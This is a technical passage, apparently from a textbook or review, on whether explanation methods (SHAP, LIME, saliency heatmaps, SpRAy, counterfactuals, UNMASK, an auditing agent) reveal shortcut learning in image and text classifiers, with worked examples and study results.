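In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested how well SHAP and LIME scores predict the effect of changing a feature. They used accurate models of wine quality and California house prices, and shifted each feature by the same amount. For house prices, changing the highest-scored feature moved the prediction more than changing the lowest-scored one in 94% of cases with either method. For wine, whose chemical measurements are correlated, this was true in 74% of cases with SHAP and 80% with LIME.

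These results are better than might be expected from Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, but comparing the top feature with the bottom one is an easy test. Across all the features, the rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, but only about 0.3 for both on wine. The sizes of the scores were even less reliable. In 33% to 70% of cases, the ratio between the top two scores did not even approximately match the ratio between the two features' effects.

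Spieker and colleagues also looked at pairs of models for which SHAP ranked different features highest. They expected each model to respond more strongly than the other to its own top feature, but in most of these pairs this did not happen. They suggest that such differences often come from the explanation method and not from the models. That conclusion is too strong, because one model may respond more strongly to both features even when the two models differ in which feature affects them more.

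In one study, researchers shifted features with SHAP scores near zero, and between 26% and 33% of them still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation. This is partly because SHAP gives a low score to a feature close to its average value, however much the model relies on it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, and an auditor who needs to rule out reliance on it should change the feature and run the model again.

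## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

Changing a feature to see whether a model relies on it works only if somebody has thought of that feature. Heatmaps, however, revealed the model's reliance on the copyright tag in the horse photographs when nobody had suspected it. Developers now use explanation methods to look for other unsuspected shortcuts. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods can find them, using networks with planted shortcuts.

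### The tag, the stripe and the blur

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. To test whether an explanation would alert her, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify ten breeds of dog. They marked the training images of one class with a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag "MGH" marked the X-rays of children in the pre-puberty group.

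They then checked by experiment which networks relied on a shortcut. If the shortcut points to class j, the spurious score is the probability that adding it to an image from which it was absent switches the network's prediction to j:

spurious score = P(prediction with shortcut = j | prediction without shortcut ≠ j)

If pasting the tag onto 1,000 X-rays changes 900 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. The study therefore doesn't cover networks that rely on a shortcut only some of the time.

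They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for 50 noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. For each method they compared pairs of heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The main comparisons were:

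- **Known shortcut.** The heatmap of a spurious network on an image with the shortcut, against an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut.** The heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network on an image without the shortcut. A high score is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would then alert the engineer.
- **False alarm.** The heatmap of a normal network on an image with the shortcut, against the same ideal map. A high score is bad here too.

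For bone age, the average scores were:

| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the network used it. None did well with the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look. The methods also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better in the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than in the one that used it (0.71). So an engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a heatmap could not conclude that the network relied on it.

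The scores for an unknown shortcut are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert anyone, but on their own scale, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the spurious and normal networks, so the heatmaps did differ. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, which could be measured by comparing two normal networks. In any case, an engineer checking for such a shortcut has only one network, so the difference would help her only if that network's heatmap also looked wrong by itself.

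The study also tested TCAV and a variant called ACE. TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept that the auditor names. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them by name, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it did not detect the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not distinguish spurious networks from normal ones. ACE finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

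The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a decision, an estimate of how much the loss on the test image would change if the training image were given more weight in training. In spurious networks, tagged training images ranked highest, but only when the test image was also tagged. A common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked images share the test image's class. Spurious networks scored better on this check, so it could give an engineer false confidence.

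### The blinded study

Similarity scores don't show what people would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each participant judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control condition showed only the model's predictions. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings were:

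| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Among those who saw heatmaps, the median rating stayed at 3 even when they had been told.

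The explanations had some effect on uninformed participants. Their median rating for the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they also rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal model. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a team that got such a rating might well release the model. Influential training images didn't help identify the faulty model, because they made people equally doubtful about both.

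### Why a clean image can hide the shortcut

If an input doesn't contain the shortcut, an attribution method may have nothing to highlight. For example, a model that relies more on a tag than on the animal might compute its score for "horse" as 2 × animal + 3 × tag, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With a baseline of zero for both features, integrated gradients attributes 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 to the tag in a tagged picture and 3 × (0 − 0) = 0 in an untagged one.

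An auditor therefore needs to look at pictures that contain the shortcut. If one horse picture in five has a tag, the chance that ten random horse pictures include none is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If only one in a hundred has a tag, the chance of missing it in a hundred pictures is still 37%. If the shortcut appears only in the training data, the test pictures will never include it. Adebayo and colleagues add that the auditor must also ask for an explanation of the class the shortcut signals. To detect a tag that signals "pre-puberty", for example, the auditor must ask for an explanation of that class.

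However, an explanation can point to a shortcut feature even when the feature is missing from the picture. With the average picture as the baseline, the tag in the example would get 3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6 on every untagged picture. The plain gradient for the tag is 3 whether the tag is there or not, although in a nonlinear network it could be close to zero. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images in which a small white square marked automobiles. The network was 98% accurate with the square and 63% accurate without it. On images without the square, the brightest point of a plain gradient map still fell in the corner where the square had been in training 56% of the time. With Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, this happened 92% of the time. Someone who repeatedly saw maps peak in an empty corner would have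 good reason to investigate. It probably helped that the square was always in the same place, and a blur or a change in colour would not produce such an obvious spot.

People can also see a shortcut in an explanation without recognising it as one. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by the markers for the left and right sides of the body. Accurate explanations displayed those markers in the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs, without labelling the markers as irrelevant. A radiologist could tell the difference, but the networks could also use the patient's position, which is harder to recognise as a problem.

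Some researchers now use another model to sort relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro did this for the concepts behind image classifiers' decisions, and many explanations contained both kinds. This saves labour, but such a model can only sort concepts already on the list.

### Tracing a decision back to the training images

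In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated a problem with explaining predictions on images that lack the shortcut feature, and proposed a way around it. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, using training pictures in which the sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The missing square caused the error, but the Grad-CAM map did not show this because the square was not in the picture.

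Their method makes a heatmap of a training picture instead:

1. For the test picture, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters.
2. Do the same for every training picture.
3. Score each training picture by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A score near 1 means that training on one picture also reduces the loss on the other, and a negative score means that it increases the loss.
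4. Choose the training pictures with the strongest influence, and calculate how each picture's score would change if each of its pixels changed slightly. Display the results as a heatmap.

As a formula, with g for a gradient with respect to the parameters, the heatmap is

∇ₓ cos( g(test picture), g(training picture x) ).

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square. The influence ranking alone is weak evidence, because any training picture of a sheep would have included the square. The heatmaps are more informative, because they could have highlighted the animal instead.

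Bacha and George tested their heatmaps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest scores in an influential picture, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%, so the highlighted pixels mattered more for that decision.

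In another test, the share of training pictures of dogs with a coloured patch varied from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network more often mistook ships with a patch for dogs, and more of the strongest pixels in the heatmaps of the training pictures fell on the patch. But the test pictures of ships had the patch too, so an ordinary heatmap might also have revealed it. The evidence that the method works when the test picture doesn't contain the shortcut comes mainly from the test with sheep. The method also requires the training data, which an outside auditor often can't get, and a person still has to look at the heatmaps and find the patch odd.

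### Signals that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues cannot be compared between different kinds of explanation and have no clear zero point. In an artificial example with a striped image, they calculated that the score for a known shortcut was 1.000 with perfect heatmaps and 0.965 with heatmaps of pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for random images, so the result probably depends on how each team scaled its images. Either way, a fixed threshold such as "above 0.75 is high" does not carry over from one experiment to another.

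Cardozo and colleagues instead asked whether a second model could identify spurious networks from their explanations:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted shortcut and 100 that do not.
2. Use 70 of each to produce explanations, and label every explanation "spurious" or "clean" according to the network it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict this label from the explanation alone.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

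The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy in the last step, where guessing would give 0.5. The idea comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, a measure from information theory of how far apart two distributions are. D is 0 when the distributions of explanations are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. An ideal classifier's average loss would be 1 − D bits. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this formula to apply, so the researchers used accuracy.

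They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two collections of computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The hardest case is an image that doesn't contain the shortcut and doesn't belong to the class it signals. The accuracies for such images were:

| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.59, 0.69, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 |
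| Influential training images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.84, 0.65 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.58, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.57 |

Explanations of clean images thus differed between spurious and clean networks, in one case enough to tell the networks apart almost perfectly, although people could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in the heatmaps. It would therefore be wrong to read the 2022 study as showing that explanations of clean images contain no information about the shortcut.

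The result is of limited use to the engineer with the knee X-rays. The classifier learned from 70 networks that all had the same shortcut, so somebody had to know the shortcut to train the classifier. Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on squares could detect stripes. If the classifier labeled her network "spurious", she still would not know what the shortcut was. The shapes are also much simpler than medical images.

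### Sorting many heatmaps at once

The plain blue padding that helped a network recognise aeroplanes is a better example of finding something unsuspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes in the photograph collection without noticing it. They found it with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps for a whole class by similarity so that a person has to inspect only a few groups. It has four main steps:

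1. Calculate a heatmap h for every image of the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to small shifts.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are and use these similarities to divide them into clusters.
4. Look for clusters that are well separated from the rest, and have a person examine them.

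Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the mathematics of the third step. The similarity of two heatmaps can be

sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² ),

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. It is common to keep only each heatmap's nearest neighbours and set the other similarities to 0. These numbers form a table S. With D for the diagonal table that contains the sum of each row of S, and I for the identity matrix, the method calculates

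L = I − D⁻¹S

and finds the eigenvalues of L, starting with the smallest. A group of heatmaps that are similar to one another and different from the rest adds an eigenvalue close to 0.

Suppose three heatmaps highlight the horse and two highlight the tag. The similarity is 1 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.19, 1, 1 and 1. The large gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.19 has one value for all three horse heatmaps and another, with the opposite sign, for both tag heatmaps, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can easily separate the two groups.

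For the classifier that relied on the copyright tag, SpRAy separated the horse pictures into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other surroundings in another. In the other two, they highlighted the tag. Upright and wide pictures formed separate groups because resizing puts the tag in a different place in each. For the aeroplane pictures, the researchers confirmed that the network relied on the padding by changing it, which strongly affected the network's output.

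SpRAy reduces the risk of looking at the wrong ten pictures, but the shortcut must appear in some of the images and not others. If every horse picture had a tag in the same corner, the tag would not create a separate cluster. Clusters of heatmaps also depend on position, so a shortcut that moves around or covers the whole picture, such as a colour cast, may not form a group. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering the scores of a deeper layer in such cases. They also found that SpRAy struggles when one group of images is very rare. The aeroplane padding is a single success, and nobody has measured how many unsuspected shortcuts SpRAy misses.

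### Current vision models

The 2022 result still holds for ordinary heatmaps of a few images. People who look at these can easily miss a shortcut they do not suspect, especially if the images don't contain it. The result does not extend to methods that search a whole dataset or the training images. The evidence for recent vision transformers and vision-language models, which relate images to text, is indirect, because no published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on them, with planted shortcuts and participants who were not told about them.

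The largest recent test concerns errors in general. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained an older convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a heatmap concentrated elsewhere should be a warning. There were many errors to detect, since between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false.

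Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. When the convolutional network's heatmap was concentrated, its prediction was slightly more often wrong at the first hospital and more often right in Vietnam, so a rule learned in one place made the detector worse in the other. The study planted no shortcut, and its measure would miss one inside the chest, such as a chest tube. Its results are still good evidence against relying on whether a heatmap looks sensible.

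Researchers have exposed shortcuts in newer models by using explanations systematically. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, with a method that attributes the similarity of two images to pairs of features. The model represented some images as similar because they contained the same written annotations.

Other researchers look inside the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found the internal features behind shortcuts such as graffiti on freight cars, but it tested seven classes whose shortcuts others had already reported. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for concepts that contribute strongly to a class inside the network but rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. Its examples are hummingbirds and, again, freight cars, so it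 remains unclear how well the search works on a model whose shortcuts are unknown.

A different approach avoids heatmaps altogether. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, cite the failure of explanations to deal with unknown or invisible features as a continuing problem. Their method asks a vision-language model to rank a collection of images by how well they match a word, such as "person". A second model writes a caption for every image, and a third extracts the things that the captions mention. For each one, the method then calculates

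Δ = share among the top-ranked images − share among all images.

When the researchers ranked a collection of faces by the word "person", captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top images of one model, AIMV2, than in the whole collection, and smiling was 12.3 points more common. Nobody had to list these features beforehand. The researchers could check 15 such results on a second collection of faces, and 14 went in the same direction.

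Imperfect captions can still give the right direction for a difference. Suppose the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, and that these rates are the same among the top images as among the rest. The measured difference is then (α − β) times the true one, so its direction is right as long as α is larger than β. A positive Δ shows only an association, however. The model may respond to something else that tends to appear with smiles, such as the way photographers light a portrait, and a captioner that never mentions lighting would leave it off the list.

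## Testing reliance by changing the input

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by erasing the copyright tag from a horse picture. The edited input x′ is called a counterfactual input, and the effect of the edit on the model's output is f(x) − f(x′), where x is the original input. Comparing a real loan applicant who wrote a formal letter with one who wrote an informal letter doesn't isolate the effect of formality, because people who write formal letters may also earn more.

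### One decision and the average over many

An auditor can repeat the edit on n inputs and average the effects:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′) ]

Very different models can have the same average change in output when an auditor changes their input. Suppose an auditor rewrites the letters of 1,000 applicants in an informal style and records how the model's estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying changes.

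| Model | Effect of the informal letter | Average fall | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Down 2 points for everyone | 2 | 2 |
| B | Down 40 points for 50 people, no change for 950 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Down 40 points for 50 people, up 40 for another 50, no change for 900 | 0 | 4 |

Under model A, the change in input affects the decision only for applicants within 2 points of the bank's cut-off. It could decide the outcome for 50 people under model B and for 100 under model C, although C has the smallest average effect. The average therefore doesn't show how many decisions could change, and permutation importance has the same limitation because it is an average over all records. A rejected applicant needs to know the effect on their own application, and an auditor looking for a pattern needs the full distribution of effects.

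The result also depends on the replacement value. Raising an applicant's income by £1,000 might not change the decision even if raising it by £15,000 would reverse it, so a finding of "no effect" applies only to the change tested.

### Counterfactual explanations

One can also choose an output and look for a change to the input that produces it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling the person affected what that change is, which doesn't require explaining how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000.

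They find the new input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input. The calculation resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the search adjusts the input. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the desired output, and the procedure raises it until the output is close enough. Their suggested distance is

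d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it gives less weight to changes in features that vary a lot. Summing absolute rather than squared changes tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

Suppose a bank's model computes income minus three times existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the bank lends at a score of 30. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 15. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for debt, raising the score takes a smaller change in income than in debt, measured in those deviations. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for missing the target is too weak, and the search stops at an income of £40,000, 5 points short. With λ = 1 it reaches £44,950, and larger values bring it closer to £45,000.

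Other changes would also bring the score to 30. The table gives the distance of each, first with the debt figure above and then for a bank whose customers' debts vary more.

| Change | Distance, debt deviation £2,500 | Distance, debt deviation £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Debt falls to zero | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Income rises to £36,000 and debt falls to £2,000 | 1.8 | 1.35 |

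All three explanations are correct for this model. Which one is "closest" depends on the distance formula and on the other customers, who have no influence on the applicant's score. If the formula squared each scaled change before adding them, the closest answer with the first debt figure would be an income of £39,600 and debts of £3,200. In a nonlinear model, the search can also reach different answers from different starting points. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several explanations, since a person may not be able to make the smallest change.

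They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. With a plain squared distance, the answers included values such as 0.3 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race and kept the same distance, the answers included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

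The recommended distance produced readable explanations. For the three white students, they changed only the exam score. For both Black students, they also changed race to white, which is good evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' explanations gave no sign of this, although the same network had assessed them. As Wachter and colleagues warn, a feature's absence from a counterfactual explanation does not show that the feature was irrelevant.

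An explanation of this kind may also not be good advice. The steps a person can take to get a different decision, which researchers call "recourse", can have side effects that the calculation ignores. An applicant might reach £45,000 by changing jobs, but if the model also counts years with the same employer, the move could lead to another refusal. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent because a reliable causal model is hard to build. This is reasonable for checking a decision or finding an error in the file, but it is a weak basis for telling someone to change jobs. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time the person applies again.

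### From correlation to use in text classifiers

A counterfactual explanation starts from one decision. An auditor who wants to know which shortcuts a model uses in general has to choose candidate features and test each on many inputs. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this in UNMASK, which they applied to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, the collection of premises and hypotheses. It has six main steps:

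1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Remove faults and duplicates.** Language models check and repair the programs, and the pipeline merges patterns that are nearly the same. This left 172.
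3. **Test the data.** A statistical test checks whether each pattern is associated with a label, in one part of a sample of 5,000 examples and again in the rest. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. **Screen the model.** On examples where a pattern points to the wrong label, the pipeline checks whether the model chooses that label more often than when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed for both models.
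5. **Edit the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program from the first step confirms that the pattern is gone. Another model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label of the new version without knowing what it should be.
6. **Measure the change.** The pipeline compares the probability that the classifier gives the associated label before and after the edit.

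The third step examines only the data, not what a model uses. It produced the odds ratio of 2.86 between negation and contradiction. The paper's introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but its tables give it for a list of 21 words.

The last step uses a paired t-test. For each example, let d be the fall in the probability of the associated label. With n examples, an average fall of d̄ and a standard deviation of s,

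t = d̄ / (s / √n).

The denominator estimates how much the average would vary from sample to sample. Suppose 400 edits lower the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Then t = 8 / (28/√400), or about 5.7, and chance would very rarely produce so large a value. Pairing helps because the probabilities differ greatly between sentences. If they had a standard deviation of 40 points before and after the edits, a test that ignored the pairing would give a t of only about 2.8.

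Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if the average fall exceeded 3 points and the test gave a p-value below 0.01. They repeated the test on models trained with three random seeds. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Five of the ten were:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
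| Hypothesis much longer than premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The test in the last row was too small to show whether the models ignore the pattern. The pattern's estimated effect on BERT is almost as large as that of negation words, but the test had only 27 examples, compared with 421 for negation. The researchers calculated that a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. The evidence that RoBERTa ignores some patterns also varies in strength. For a word like "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, 78 examples gave a t close to zero. The test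 for opposite absolutes had only 47 examples, and its result was less clear.

GPT-4o removed every listed pattern it could from a sentence at once, so the confirmed effects are probably too large to attribute to any single pattern. In one example about temples in Nepal, a single edit removed four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured fall as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. The Nepal edit, however, also replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". "Cannot" is a negation too, but it was not on the list of 21 words, so the program counted the negation as removed. If BERT responds to negation in general, such an edit understates its reliance on negation.

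A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their label. If the other five had changed from contradiction to neutral, and the model had correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points for each, these five alone would lower the average by 8 points. The five were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", so the real error is likely much smaller, though it still matters when the measured effect is only a few points.

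The same procedure found no reliance in a BERT model that judged film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava tested five lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent" on one collection of reviews and eight on another, and the average changes were below 1 point. They expected this because such words are part of what the task measures. But the edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so other words still expressed it. A small change therefore shows only that the model can do without a particular word list in those reviews. The model may still use the words. When the researchers erased the directions associated with the eight lists from its internal representation, accuracy on one collection fell from 92% to 72%.

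UNMASK can't show whether a confirmed feature is a shortcut, either. In a test on online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, both models relied on all ten patterns. Removing racial or ethnic terms, often together with other patterns, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 49 points. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are relevant to whether a comment is toxic.

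### An agent that designs the tests

Images have no ready-made list of words to remove. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the whole investigation to an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent receives an image model and a target such as "vase", but no list of possible shortcuts. It works in rounds:

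1. Look at real images to which the model gives high scores, and propose features that might explain them.
2. Create images or edit existing ones to test each idea, then run the model on them.
3. State a conclusion, such as "the model prefers vases with flowers".
4. Check it on ten new images that have the feature and ten that lack it. If the scores don't separate the two groups well enough, start another round with these results.

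Most investigations took two to four rounds. Ten rounds, the maximum, cost about $3.

The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, including reliance on an object's colour or material, its surroundings, and the age or gender of the person with it. They built each model from two existing ones, one that detected the object and one that checked for the chosen feature. The combined model lowered its score when the feature was missing, so the researchers knew which feature each model relied on.

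They measured accuracy by how well the agent's description predicted whether new images would get high or low scores. Accuracy improved with further rounds and approached that of the true description. The agent also did better than earlier methods without the self-check, including one that ran ten separate agents and kept the best answer. But for descriptions of strong reliance, GPT-4 judged this agent's closer to the truth than a rival's only about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither measure shows for how many of the 130 models the agent named the right feature.

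Ten additional models relied on two features each. Five gave a high score only if both features were present, and the agent found both in four of these models. One of the five, for example, gave a bench a high score only if it was wooden and on a beach, and the agent concluded that this model favored "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". The other five models gave a high score if either feature was present. The agent found both features in one of these, one feature in another, and neither in the remaining three.

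Li and colleagues think that the agent tends to stop after finding one feature. A model that responds to either of two features is also hard to test by changing one thing at a time. For example, its score for a wooden bench on a beach falls only when the tester replaces both the wood and the beach.

The agent was also less accurate when the built-in reliance ran against common associations, such as a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties on women. The agent's image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. This kind of bias affects both the ideas an agent proposes and the images it uses to test them. However, the agent could often work around faulty images. When the researchers made the image generator return unrelated pictures for half the requests, the agent noticed the problem in 80% of those cases.

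Li and colleagues then tested existing models. In YOLOv8, which they used to detect objects for autonomous driving, the agent found that crosswalks raised the scores for pedestrians. The average score was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one on generated images, and 0.49 with and 0.07 without on real photographs. In CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, a classroom raised the score for "teacher" from 0.17 to 0.22 on generated images but only from 0.23 to 0.25 on real ones.

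These figures compare separate groups of pictures, and people on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or easier to see. The pedestrian result is a strong reason to investigate further, but it would be more convincing if erasing the crosswalks from the same photographs lowered the scores.

### Edited chest X-rays

Editing medical images is harder, because a convincing change requires knowing what a disease looks like. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator trained on chest X-rays so that it could add a disease to an existing X-ray. The user supplies the X-ray and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass".

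The researchers tried to add each of eight conditions to 100 normal films and had two readers assess the 800 results. About 93% looked realistic. Six of the conditions appeared in 89% to 99% of the films meant to show them. Emphysema appeared in only 76% and small nodules in 70%, so the researchers dropped both.

The researchers used the other six conditions to test four published models that look for several diseases at once. If a model judges each disease by its own signs, adding a lung mass should not make it much more confident that the patient has a hernia. All four models raised their predictions for diseases the researchers had not requested. Ark+ showed the least evidence of this, but adding a mass still moved films up by 20 to 58 percentile points in its predictions for every other disease. In ElixrB, another large model, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by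 58 to 75 points.

The models seem to have learned partly to recognise sick patients in general. But the size of a percentile shift does not show how many diagnoses would change, because a percentile is a film's rank among other films. If most normal films have almost the same score, a tiny increase in one film's score can move it past many others.

The edits also changed more than requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of films to which the researchers had tried to add something else, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. Heart disease often causes this fluid, so the combination is medically plausible, and a model that reports an enlarged heart in such a film may be right. Cooke and colleagues report the median shift, which limits the influence of findings that appear in a minority of films, so their evidence is better for diseases that the editor seldom added by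 accident.

They also acknowledge that the edited films could contain changes too subtle for a radiologist to see. A model might respond to traces left by the image generator instead of the mass. One way to check would be to run a normal film through the generator without adding a disease and see whether the predictions still change.

When the researchers trained a new model on real and edited films together, it mostly stopped treating one disease as a sign of another. However, the edits introduced a small new shortcut. Each edited film had exactly one requested condition, so the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

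### Keeping everything else the same

When features depend on each other, an auditor can change one feature alone or also change the features it affects. Suppose the auditor changes an applicant's marital status from married to divorced. Keeping household income the same measures the direct effect of the marital status column. Lowering income by as much as a divorce typically reduces it measures the effect of the divorce on the model's decision, including the part that comes through income. A lender could pass the first test and fail the second, so the auditor has to state which effect the test measures.

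Edits can also produce impossible records, just as shuffling a column can. Restricting each value to its feature's range in the training data rules out a grade average of −1.6, but not a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

A control edit can show how much of an effect comes from the editing itself. If making a letter less formal lowers the chance of approval by 6 percentage points, and rewording the letter at the same level of formality lowers that chance by 4, then formality accounts for only about 2 points. An auditor who tested only the first edit would overestimate the model's reliance on formality.

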